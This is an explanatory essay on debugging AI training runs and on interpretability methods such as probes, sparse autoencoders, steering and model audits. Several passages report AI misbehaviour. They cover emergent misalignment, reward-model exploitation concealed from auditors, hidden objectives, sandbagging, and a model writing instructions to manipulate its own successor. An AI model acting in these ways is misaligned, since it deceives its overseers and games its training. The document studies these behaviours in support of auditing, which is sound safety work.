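*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024) reports that even changing the default value of one input from 0 to −1 can drastically change a system's behaviour. In a more shocking case, GPT-4o recommended robbing banks after being trained on bad car-maintenance advice.

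The principle is a warning about what may happen. Developers do improve models, so not every change alters everything that matters. But any change might, which makes the fifth step of debugging much larger. The programmer who fixed the decimal comparison can skip the tests for printing, but a developer who retrains a model on decimals can't safely leave any of its behaviour untested. Sculley and colleagues recommend watching for changes in a system's predictions and computing its scores separately for different slices of the data.

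### A shared random seed

Faults in the training code are the easiest kind to debug, because a person wrote the faulty line. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes several that the company ran into while training SmolLM3, an openly published model with 3 billion parameters. The company trained it on 11 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) using 384 GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI training.

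Within hours of the launch, training speed dropped sharply. The drops coincided with slow disk reads, because the shared storage had run out of room and was moving training data elsewhere. The team copied the data to every machine, but sharp drops continued. It then reproduced them on any single machine it picked, which ruled out broken hardware. The drops became smaller when the team planned for 32,000 training steps instead of about 3 million. This pointed to the data loader, the program that feeds text to the model, which was building an index that grew with the number of steps.

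The team swapped in a different data loader, and the speed recovered. Then the loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce, became noisier. The new loader read long documents in order, so a single poor-quality file of code could fill a whole batch. The team fixed this by shuffling the data beforehand.

Training then ran smoothly for two days. At about 1 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was scoring worse on evaluations than its predecessor, SmolLM2, had at the same point, even though SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion parameters and a weaker data mix. SmolLM3's loss was falling and its scores were rising, but too slowly. The team noticed only because it had kept intermediate versions of SmolLM2 for comparison.

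The team had already tested each change to the architecture and the data in smaller experiments, so it suspected the few untested differences in the training software. The most obvious was tensor parallelism. SmolLM3 needed too much memory for one GPU during training, so the software split the model's matrices between two, whereas SmolLM2 had fitted on one. The smaller SmolLM3 experiments had used the same split, and their results had made sense, presumably because the team was comparing runs that all had the same fault.

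To test the suspicion, the team trained a model of SmolLM2's size with SmolLM3's set-up, once with the split and once without. The split version had a consistently higher loss and lower scores. The team then compared the weights from the two versions and found the fault. Both GPUs had started their random-number generators from the same number, called a seed, so they produced the same "random" sequence, and the two halves of a split matrix didn't start out independent of each other.

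A simple case shows why this is wasteful. Suppose two units in a layer start with identical incoming weights, and the next layer also gives their outputs identical weights. The same small change to either unit then has the same effect on the error, so gradient descent adjusts both equally. They stay identical, and the second computes nothing new. Hugging Face claims only that the starting weights were correlated and that this made training less efficient, and the duplication in a real network may well be less exact.

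The team fixed the fault by adding each GPU's number to its seed. Runs with and without the split then matched. As a further check, the team trained a 3-billion-parameter model with SmolLM2's recipe. This model beat the original SmolLM2, and SmolLM3 beat both, as expected. Because the team had tested nearly everything else in advance, it found and fixed the fault within a day of noticing the gap.

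The team restarted the run after 1 trillion tokens of training. Some faults can be corrected while a run continues, but this one had affected half the weights from the start. The team expected that continuing would produce a model no better than SmolLM2 for almost twice the cost. The reset and debugging used 46,080 GPU-hours, a sixth of the 276,480 in the main run. Planned experiments used another 115,200.

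The SmolLM3 team did all of its debugging at the level of the training code, without needing to know what any weight does. It helped that there was a correct state to restore, since anyone who knows why developers initialise weights randomly can agree that the two halves should have had different seeds.

### Why such faults stay silent

Unlike ordinary programs, which often stop when something goes wrong, training tends to continue, because gradient descent will adjust the parameters to suit even a faulty calculation. *TTrace* (2025) defines silent bugs as those that cause no crash or error message but produce a training result the developer didn't intend. A run with such a bug can have much the same loss curve as a correct run.

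One common mistake is to leave out the command that clears the old slope before each training step. In the one-parameter network that multiplies its input by w, w starts at 1 and should end at 3. With correct code and a step size of 0.01, w reaches 1.68 after five steps. Without the command, each step also uses all the earlier slopes, and w reaches 2.98 after five steps. It then passes 3, rises to about 5 and keeps swinging back and forth. A developer who looked only at the first five steps would prefer the faulty code.

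Automatic monitoring mostly looks for more obvious problems, such as sudden jumps in the loss. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on another open model, describes a system that messages the engineers after a moderate jump and restarts the training after a severe and lasting one. Developers often get past such jumps without learning what caused them. The K2-V2 system would probably have sent no alerts during SmolLM3's two smooth days.

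Testing the model before training starts doesn't catch most of these bugs either. *torchtest2* (2026) presents a tool for such tests and examines 18 silent errors collected for another tool, TrainCheck. No test of the model itself could have caught 15 of them, which included data lost in transfers between GPUs, compiler bugs, and the missing command to clear the slope. The sample is small and contains only errors that somebody eventually noticed. TrainCheck instead infers rules that training should obey and checks them while the training runs, according to *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026).

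### Monitors for particular faults

A fault that builds up slowly in the parameters may show up late in the loss, and the longer the delay, the more computing the developer wastes. DeepSeek-V3's final pretraining run took nearly 2.8 million GPU-hours, at a rental cost of about $5.6 million, so losing a sixth of it would cost over $900,000. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes working out how a particular fault damages the parameters and then measuring that damage directly.

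One of their monitors concerns attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier words influence the current one. Developers usually compute it with a fast program called FlashAttention. At low numerical precision, its rounding errors during training can lean in the same direction again and again. The consistent part of the error then grows in proportion to the number of steps n, while the random part grows only with √n:

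sum of errors after n steps ≈ nM + (a random part of size about √n)

Suppose the average error per step, M, is 0.01 and the random part of each error has a typical size of 1. After 100 steps, the consistent part adds up to 1 and the random part to about 10. After a million steps, the consistent part adds up to 10,000 and the random part to about 1,000. The fault should therefore show up as recent parameter changes that increasingly point in a few directions.

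To measure this, Huang and colleagues subtract the attention parameters of 500 steps earlier from the current ones, and split the difference into independent directions. Each direction has a share p of the total squared size, and the effective number of directions is

exp( −Σ p log p )

If four directions have equal shares of the total, the result is 4. If one direction has 85% and three others have 5% each, the result is 1.8. A cruder measure, called stable rank, divides 1 by the largest share, which gives 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

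The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model, deliberately cutting the precision of two quantities in the attention calculation to three different degrees. The table compares the most severe version with a fault-free run at step 15,000.

| Measure | Share of the fault-free run's value |
| --- | --- |
| Stable rank of the weights | 96% |
| Effective directions of the weights | 97% |
| Size of recent changes | 104% |
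| Effective directions of recent changes | 87% |
| Stable rank of recent changes | 51% |

Around step 15,000, the loss was still falling and the model's test accuracy was improving. The loss didn't begin to rise until around step 19,000. With a milder fault, it began to rise at step 36,000. By step 35,000 of that run, the effective number of directions, measured by how the changes affected attention scores, was already 26% below normal. For the mildest fault it was 10% below normal, but the researchers mark no rise in the loss for that run. A developer can't tell from a deviation alone how soon a run will fail, or whether it will.

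Their other monitor is for mixture-of-experts models, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many "experts", or groups of parameters. Developers have monitored the similarity between the router's weights for different experts. But a component shared by all these weights can make them more similar without affecting routing, because it adds the same amount to every expert's score. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 7, 6 and 5. The similarity also varies widely among healthy models. It is close to 0 in GPT-OSS-120B and about 0.5 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, although both spread their probabilities across experts about equally.

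Huang and colleagues therefore measure the entropy of the router's probabilities for each token. With 128 experts, the entropy is at most log 128, or 4.85, and falls to zero if one expert gets all the probability. When the researchers raised the learning rate (the size of the training steps) without balancing the load between experts, entropy fell earlier and further. At the highest rate, it stayed low even with load balancing.

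The two monitors also help locate a fault. At step 15,000 in the run with the severe attention fault, the attention measure was about 13% below normal, while router entropy differed from normal by less than 0.6%. Removing the router's counterweight changed router entropy far more than it changed the attention measure.

This evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers caused the faults themselves and compared the results with a fault-free run. The comparison matters because healthy changes to the parameters can also be concentrated, but a company is unlikely to train a frontier model twice just for this comparison. The monitors are based on knowledge of how errors enter the parameters, not of what the parameters compute. Each monitor also has to be designed for a particular fault. Comparing the two halves of SmolLM3's matrices before training would have taken very little time,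 but nobody thought to do it.

### Averages that hide rare failures

Faults can also go unnoticed in reinforcement learning. In *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (Microsoft, January 2026), Aditya Challapally describes training agents that use tools, such as programs whose output the model reads before it continues. The usual measurements, such as the loss, the average reward and the average distance from the reference model, can all look stable while rare failures grow in the parts of the model's output that follow a tool call.

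Suppose 98% of an agent's tokens come from ordinary text and 2% follow a tool call. To track how far the new model has moved from the reference model, developers record the absolute value of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for each token. Early in training, this is 0.05 for ordinary text and 0.5 after tool calls, so the average is 0.059. Later, it falls to 0.02 for ordinary text and rises to 2 after tool calls. The average is almost unchanged at 0.060, even though the two models' probabilities after tool calls now typically differ by a factor of more than 7.

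Tool calls make training noisier because they bring in text that the reference model would seldom have encountered, and the model gives a low probability to much of what follows. If training raises the probability of a token by one percentage point from 50%, the ratio of new to old is 1.02. If it raises it by one point from 0.1%, the ratio is 11. The noise grows with the square of this ratio, and the square is about 1.04 in the first case and 121 in the second. A few unusual tokens can then dominate the updates. As training goes on, agents spend more of their time in such situations.

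According to Microsoft, by the time the averages move, engineers often blame the optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into parameter changes. Adjusting it may delay the failure but doesn't reliably prevent it. In a small experiment, the extreme ratios grew steadily after tool calls but not in ordinary text, and restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth. The effect of this restriction is better evidence for the explanation than the graphs of growing ratios alone. Challapally says he designed the experiment for diagnostic clarity rather than statistical power, and he doesn't claim exact thresholds. The article also promotes Microsoft's own diagnostic software. Its main recommendation is to measure what follows tool calls separately, which is close to what Sculley and colleagues advised more than ten years earlier.

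### The goblins

OpenAI also used separate counts to solve its best-known case of a learned habit. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The creatures appeared in metaphors and seemed harmless, and OpenAI didn't find the numbers especially alarming.

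No test had failed. One of OpenAI's methods for finding unreported faults uses AI judges to search past conversations for users who grew more upset as the conversation went on. That method would probably have missed the goblins, since some people found them charming.

Both staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI broke the figures down by "personality", a setting that let users choose ChatGPT's style. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had picked up the habit from a trend on the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

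The Nerdy system prompt told the model to be playful, which explained part of the difference. But it didn't explain why the habit kept growing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited or how much higher the scores were. The percentage would fit 16 out of 21 datasets or 160 out of 210, and the larger number would be much stronger evidence. Even a small bonus can make a habit common over repeated rounds of training, as the reward formula shows.

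This did not explain why goblins also appeared in answers without the Nerdy prompt, which that reward had never scored. OpenAI tracked the creature words during training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. Its explanation is that the style transferred from one setting to the other, and that a feedback loop may have contributed. In that loop, rewarded answers contained the creature words, OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learned the words from those examples. Sculley and colleagues had warned of such loops in 2015, writing that a system can influence the choice of its own future training data. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most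 mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then it had already started training GPT-5.5. Employees who tested that model in Codex immediately noticed that it liked to mention goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction against it. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* found the instruction in a file that OpenAI had published. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as telling the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless this is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The instruction did not remove the habit from the model's parameters. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblin references.

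### What a full explanation would add

Hugging Face and OpenAI both found a cause in the training set-up, but neither explained the network's internal computation. Hugging Face has stronger evidence for its cause. It trained two otherwise identical models, one with the matrices split and one without, and then matched them by changing the seed. James Woodward's account of explanation requires this kind of intervention. OpenAI reports no pair of models trained with and without the Nerdy reward.

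Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but retiring it also removed the prompt that invited playful language. GPT-5.5 launched without that personality and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. This fits the explanation that the habit had spread through the training data, but the two models must have differed in many other ways. OpenAI's account is probably right, though a later model trained without the reward and the creature examples would test it better.

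Developers can therefore debug many problems without mechanistic understanding. It helps if they can count the fault, compare cases that differ in only one respect, and wait for another round of training. The SmolLM3 team could do all three and found the cause in a day. OpenAI took months, partly because there is no correct number of times for a chatbot to mention goblins. Nobody would suspect a model with a faulty seed if it outperformed its predecessor, and a slightly whimsical chatbot is not obviously faulty either.

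Ordinary software has disasters too. Sculley and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. Some repairs also don't need a full explanation. Nobody expects the programmer who fixes a decimal comparison to explain the transistors, and tracing the seed's effect through billions of weights would have added little to the repair. With the goblins, however, the unexplained part is the learned habit itself. OpenAI can say which reward favoured it, but not which computations produce it or why they also run when nobody has asked for a playful answer.

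With this knowledge, OpenAI might have repaired GPT-5.5 directly instead of instructing it to suppress the habit. It might have identified the raccoons and pigeons as parts of the same habit, instead of having to search for further words and judge which were tics. It might also have predicted before training that rewarding one personality would affect the others. It is a separate question whether looking inside a model can make any of this possible in practice.

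These uses matter more when the fault is serious. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six other kinds of misbehaviour and said it would publish such reports whether or not it had "fully explained or mitigated" the behaviour. In 27 cases during training, an unreleased model wrote summaries of its work that included instructions aimed at manipulating the later instance of itself that would take over the task. A count like this is enough to warn other developers. To decide whether the model is safe to use for other work, OpenAI also needs to know whether the tendency appears outside such summaries, since it could spread as the goblins did beyond the setting where they were rewarded.

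## What looking inside a model adds to steering and debugging

OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's goblins to a reward signal without finding the computations that produce them. Researchers who look for such computations start with the model's activations, which form a long list of numbers for each token at each layer. Most methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted sum of these numbers that rises when the concept is present. Researchers disagree about how widely this assumption holds.

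### Detecting a concept and adding it

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To build one for French, a researcher collects activations from French and other texts, and adjusts a list of weights w and a number b until

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

is close to 1 for French and close to 0 for the rest. Here w · h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results.

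Suppose h has only two numbers. French text adds 1 to the first, and long sentences add 1 to both. A probe that used only the first number would misclassify long English sentences as French. A better probe subtracts the second number from the first, so w = (1, −1), and sentence length cancels out.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. To check, researchers add a vector v (a list as long as h) to the activations while the model is running:

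h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how strongly the direction is added. If the model now writes French, the direction affects its output. Researchers call adding a direction activation steering. They can also remove a direction, which is a form of ablation. In an ablation experiment, researchers change or remove one component to see what difference it makes.

A simple choice for v is the average h for French texts minus the average h for other texts. If the sentences are equally long in both sets, v is (1, 0), which adds only French. The best direction for detecting a concept can be a poor one for steering. Steering with the probe's weights, (1, −1), would add two units of French but also subtract one unit of sentence length, because (1, −1) equals 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1).

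### Finding concepts nobody asked about

A researcher has to name a concept before building a probe for it, which is a problem for debugging because the fault may not have a name yet. Examining individual neurons, the single units of the network, doesn't help much either. According to Amodei, the vast majority of neurons in language models respond to an incoherent mix of words and concepts, because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

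A model can represent three concepts with two numbers if the concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one concept is present, it reads as 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others, and setting negative readings to zero removes the interference. When two are present, each reads as only 0.5. The arrangement works well as long as the concepts seldom occur together.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the formulas for a common version:

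z = σ(hW₁ + b₁)

ĥ = zW₂ + b₂

The first line turns h into a much longer list z, whose entries are called features, and σ sets every entry below a threshold to zero. The second line tries to rebuild h from the features that remain. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

With λ = 0.1, three active features and a squared error of 0.5 give a total of 0.8, while ten active features and a squared error of 0.1 give 1.1. Training minimizes this total, so it would favor the three features, even though they reconstruct h less accurately.

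Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly, or have an AI model do so, and give the feature a label. They can check the label by fixing the feature's activation z_f at a chosen value α. Row f of W₂, written d_f, contains what the feature contributes to the rebuilt activations, so the change comes to

h′ = h + (α − z_f) d_f

Developers can amplify a feature through activation steering, using the feature's own direction as the steering vector v. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge this way, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

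Sparse autoencoders can describe what is active inside a model, but only partly. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

Circuit tracing tries to show how features lead to one another. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". Researchers build a simplified copy of the network out of features and estimate each link as

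contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight of the connection from s to t

If the "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to "Texas" has a weight of 0.6, it contributes 1.2 to "Texas". Following the largest contributions gives a diagram of the model's steps. Anthropic's researchers checked the diagram by replacing the "Texas" features in the original model with "California" ones, and the answer changed to Sacramento. Of all these methods, circuit tracing comes closest to a mechanistic explanation, but each diagram covers only one prompt. When Amodei wrote his 2025 essay, researchers had found a small number of circuits by hand, and he expects there are millions.

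### The best explanations did not steer best

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with plain prompting and fine-tuning. It used 500 concepts taken from the feature labels of existing sparse autoencoders for two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Another language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept, including some without the concept.

The detection test measured how well each method could tell texts with the concept from texts without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test texts included traps, such as an ambiguous word used in the wrong sense. For the steering test, the model answered everyday instructions while a method pushed it towards the concept. An AI judge then gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently, and the final score was the harmonic mean:

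3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give a final score of 1.5, but a single zero makes the final score zero. A model that can only repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" therefore fails. The researchers chose the best steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested that strength on the other half.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
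| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA trains a small addition to the parameters. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains a single direction for both detecting and steering. Prompting scored highest on the steering test, although it doesn't show what happens inside the model. The probe was among the best detectors but came last in this table. When the researchers used their labelled examples to pick better features from the sparse autoencoders, detection rose to 0.917, but steering fell to 0.157. A classifier that only counted the words in a text, without any access to the model, reached 0.914 for detection.

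Bad labels caused part of the failure, as Wu and colleagues had suspected. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this with posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched features to the tags of the posts that activated them, kept the best 50 matches for each site and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several sites, steering came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*. It still scored lower than prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels.

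Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in products than in research. A developer who wants a poem about baseball is better off asking the model for one than steering it. Steering with a feature is more useful for checking whether its label is right.

### Editing a fact somewhere else

Knowing where a model stores a fact ought to help a developer change it. In 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They used a method called causal tracing. In their example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then copies the original activations from one place in the network back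 into the noisy run:

tracing effect = p(Seattle | noise, activations restored) − p(Seattle | noise)

A large effect suggests that the restored activations carry the fact.

The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J got right and replaced each with a false one, using an editing method called ROME that changes one set of weights in one layer. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved. An edit that raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.99 scored 0.97 / 0.98, or about 99%. Edits to layer 6, the usual choice, also averaged about 99%, but they did not work better for facts that causal tracing located in that layer. The correlation between the tracing results and the edit scores was −0.13 in layer 6 and close to zero in most other layers.

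The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for a fact's location to explain. Information passes through many layers before it reaches the output, so an edit at any of several points can change the output, even away from where the fact is stored.

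Hase and colleagues also tried four variants of the editing task. In one, designed to resemble causal tracing, the tracing results predicted success to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better. Causal tracing could still be right about where the facts are, but these results show that knowing where a fact is may not tell developers where to edit the model to change it.

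### When steering starts to work

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested activation steering on copies of the model CrystalCoder saved at different stages of training. The researchers gave each copy a little dialogue training, found a direction for each of six emotions by contrasting paired texts, and added that direction to the activations at ten layers. ChatGPT rated the emotion in the answers.

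Steering towards anger had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, when the effect rose sharply. The model could already write angrily before then when prompted to. Steering towards fear also began to work fairly early, but steering towards surprise, disgust and sadness began to work later and stayed weak. The researchers propose that a model can express a concept while its activations for that concept are still mixed up with those for others, but that adding a vector works only once the concept has a distinct direction. They used the same steering strength and the same method of finding directions throughout, so earlier copies of the model might have responded to a different vector.

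A study in *Science* in February 2026, led by Mikhail Belkin and Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, suggests that finished models respond to a wide range of such vectors. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the team steered large open models such as Llama and DeepSeek towards 512 concepts, including fears, moods and places. Finding the vector for a concept took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one GPU. The method also worked in Chinese and Hindi, improved the translation of Python code into C++, and helped identify made-up answers. Newer and larger models were easier to steer.

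The team couldn't test closed models such as Claude, because activation steering requires access to a model's activations. Only the developer can steer a closed model this way.

### An audit with a known answer

Steering tests start with a known target, but an auditor who suspects that something is wrong with a model may not know what to look for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes an exercise in which one group at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and four other teams tried to find it.

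The first group trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about reward models, the AI models that score answers during training. The documents described 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. The group then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of them and to conceal this. Haiku also began to exploit the remaining five, so it had apparently learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly favoured.

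| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | Found it |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 31 | Found it |
| 3 | Weights and training data | 10 | Found it |
| 4 | Conversation only | Over 70 | Did not find it |

Team 1's only active member gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the features it activated. After almost 200 features, this member found one that was most active on the invented documents. Team 2 listed the model's odd habits and followed related features to the same documents. Team 3 wrote the openings of supposedly private notes for the model to continue, and the continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these words, but first found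 the documents by searching for some invented names. Team 4 also noticed strange behaviour, but couldn't rule out that someone had trained each habit separately.

An ordinary search for documents with a similar meaning gave Marks and colleagues reason to doubt that the fastest result was a success for interpretability. With team 1's sentence as the query, one of the invented documents ranked 20th, and the search used a small, separate model rather than the one under investigation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on access to the training data. Team 3 had access to the weights but in practice used only conversations and data, and team 4 had neither weights nor data, so the exercise provides little evidence about what access to the weights adds by itself.

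Features did better than the search when the researchers gave the model an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with unwanted chocolate. The features still led to the invented documents, whereas searching for such examples usually failed. Features were less reliable for steering. Strengthening the relevant feature made the model less likely to exploit some of the 52 errors, and the researchers didn't know why.

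Comparing four teams of different sizes can't settle which tools work best, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the teams with an AI agent. They ran it 16 times on each of 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools. Each model had one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and had been trained not to admit it. The agent could make up to ten final guesses per run. With conversation alone, its guesses included the right behaviour in about 37% of runs. The best tools raised this to just over 50%. They used a second AI model to write a wide variety of prompts for the agent to try, and did not look inside the model being tested.

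Tools that read activations had mixed results but helped a lot in some cases. Ordinary conversation never revealed that one group of models opposed AI regulation. A sparse autoencoder showed that features for AI governance and regulation were among the most active on 50 generic prompts, and the agent then asked about the subject. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced good evidence on their own often failed to improve the agent's results, because the agent used them too little, followed false leads or drew the wrong conclusion.

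Talking to a model isn't always enough to audit it. The longer *AuditBench* (2026) paper mentions a game by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors without internal access could not identify models that underperformed on purpose.

### From an unwanted answer to a feature

OpenAI has used features to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained narrowly on bad advice starts to behave maliciously more broadly. Its researchers compared GPT-4o's features before and after such training, selected those whose activity had changed most, and steered with them to see which affected the behaviour. Several of the features that had become more active were for misaligned personas. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that several of those that had become less active were for helpful assistants and promoted aligned behaviour.

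This comparison requires a copy of the model from before the fault appeared. It also begins with features that changed, and a feature can change a lot without contributing to the answer a developer is worried about. In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, turned to attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a particular output. A common estimate is

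contribution of f ≈ z_f × (slope of the output's log-probability with respect to z_f)

A feature's estimated contribution is its activation multiplied by the slope, so an activation of 5 with a slope of 0.2 gives 1, and an activation of 50 with a slope of zero gives 0. The estimate treats the network as linear near its current state, so researchers still have to change the feature and see whether the answer changes.

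In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported evidence of a global workspace in language models. The term comes from a theory of the brain in which a small amount of information at a time becomes available to many separate processes. If language models have something similar, auditors could read the workspace instead of checking millions of features. Others have replicated the main claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. But the method describes the workspace in single tokens, which limits what it can express. Gurnee and colleagues also concede that a model may carry out well-practised misbehaviour without it showing up in the workspace.

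### How much to expect

Amodei wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared this to an MRI scan that doctors repeat before and after treatment. His main argument was that a model's behaviour is poor evidence of whether it deceives people, because a deceptive model could also lie when asked. He was more cautious about the full version of the scan, which he bet would arrive within five to ten years.

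Less than three months before 2027, the public evidence is some way short of Anthropic's goal of detecting "most" model problems. In *AuditBench*, the agent failed to find the right answer in nearly half of its runs even with the best tools, although each model had only a single, deliberately planted behaviour. The kind of fine-tuning used to plant these behaviours often leaves clear traces in the activations, so natural faults may be harder to find. However, a skilled human team might do better than the agent, and Anthropic may have better tools than the published ones. The goal is also hard to check, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's problems.

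Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has lowered its ambitions. In March 2025 it reported that simple probes recognised harmful requests better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoders, and it made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December it published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which advises researchers to begin with a concrete problem, measure progress on a task, and try the simplest method first, even if that is just talking to the model. The results of *AxBench* and the semantic search in Anthropic's exercise support this advice. But a probe finds only what somebody has thought to look for, and an easily measured task may have little in common with detecting a model that hides its aims. Some basic research is therefore probably still worth funding.

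Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that years of work had produced little of practical value, and that this was to be expected. People can't explain the behaviour of complex systems such as weather and brains by listing what each small part does, and there may be no explanation of a network with a vast number of parameters that is short enough for a person to grasp. They recommended working from the top down, by studying and steering patterns spread across many neurons.

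Their argument is strong against the hope of explaining a whole model, but weaker against partial explanations, since doctors can often locate a tumour without understanding the whole brain. OpenAI's persona features are one such partial explanation. The top-down alternative also looks inside the model, and its results are mixed. Linear artificial tomography, a top-down method that Hendrycks helped to develop, scored 0.127 for steering in *AxBench*, below sparse autoencoders. The *Science* study, which takes a similar approach, had much better results on its own tests.

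In their 2025 review of the field's open problems, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues want to continue the mechanistic programme but grant much of the criticism. Researchers have no established theory of what a network's basic parts are. Sparse autoencoders leave some of the activity unexplained, and a label that fits a feature's top examples is only a hypothesis until someone tests it on new cases. People can still use a tool before they have a theory of it when the tool finds something, as OpenAI did when it steered with persona features to check what they did. An auditor who finds a feature for deception has a lead, even if the list of features is incomplete. If she finds none, she can't conclude that the model is honest, because the autoencoder may not have learned that feature.

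## How much of the progress is trial and error

Developers built today's models without most of the knowledge that interpretability researchers are looking for. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) is optimistic about theory, but acknowledges that people still train neural networks with methods found largely through trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. But "trial and error" can mean anything from guessing to a careful programme of experiments.

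A developer choosing the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, could search blindly by trying random values and keeping the best one. In a guided search, she would start from a value that worked for a similar model, test a few others on a smaller version of her model and use the best one for the large model. With a theory of how training works, she could calculate the right value.

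Developers who search blindly should be no more likely to succeed on their hundredth guess than on their first. If experience guides them, their guesses should improve and small experiments should predict the results of large ones, even when nobody can explain why. Turing described a similar situation, in which a teacher can partly predict a learning machine's behavior without knowing what goes on inside it. Crediting a theory requires more, because the theory has to make a prediction before the experiment, from premises that nobody adjusted to fit the result.

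### One change at a time

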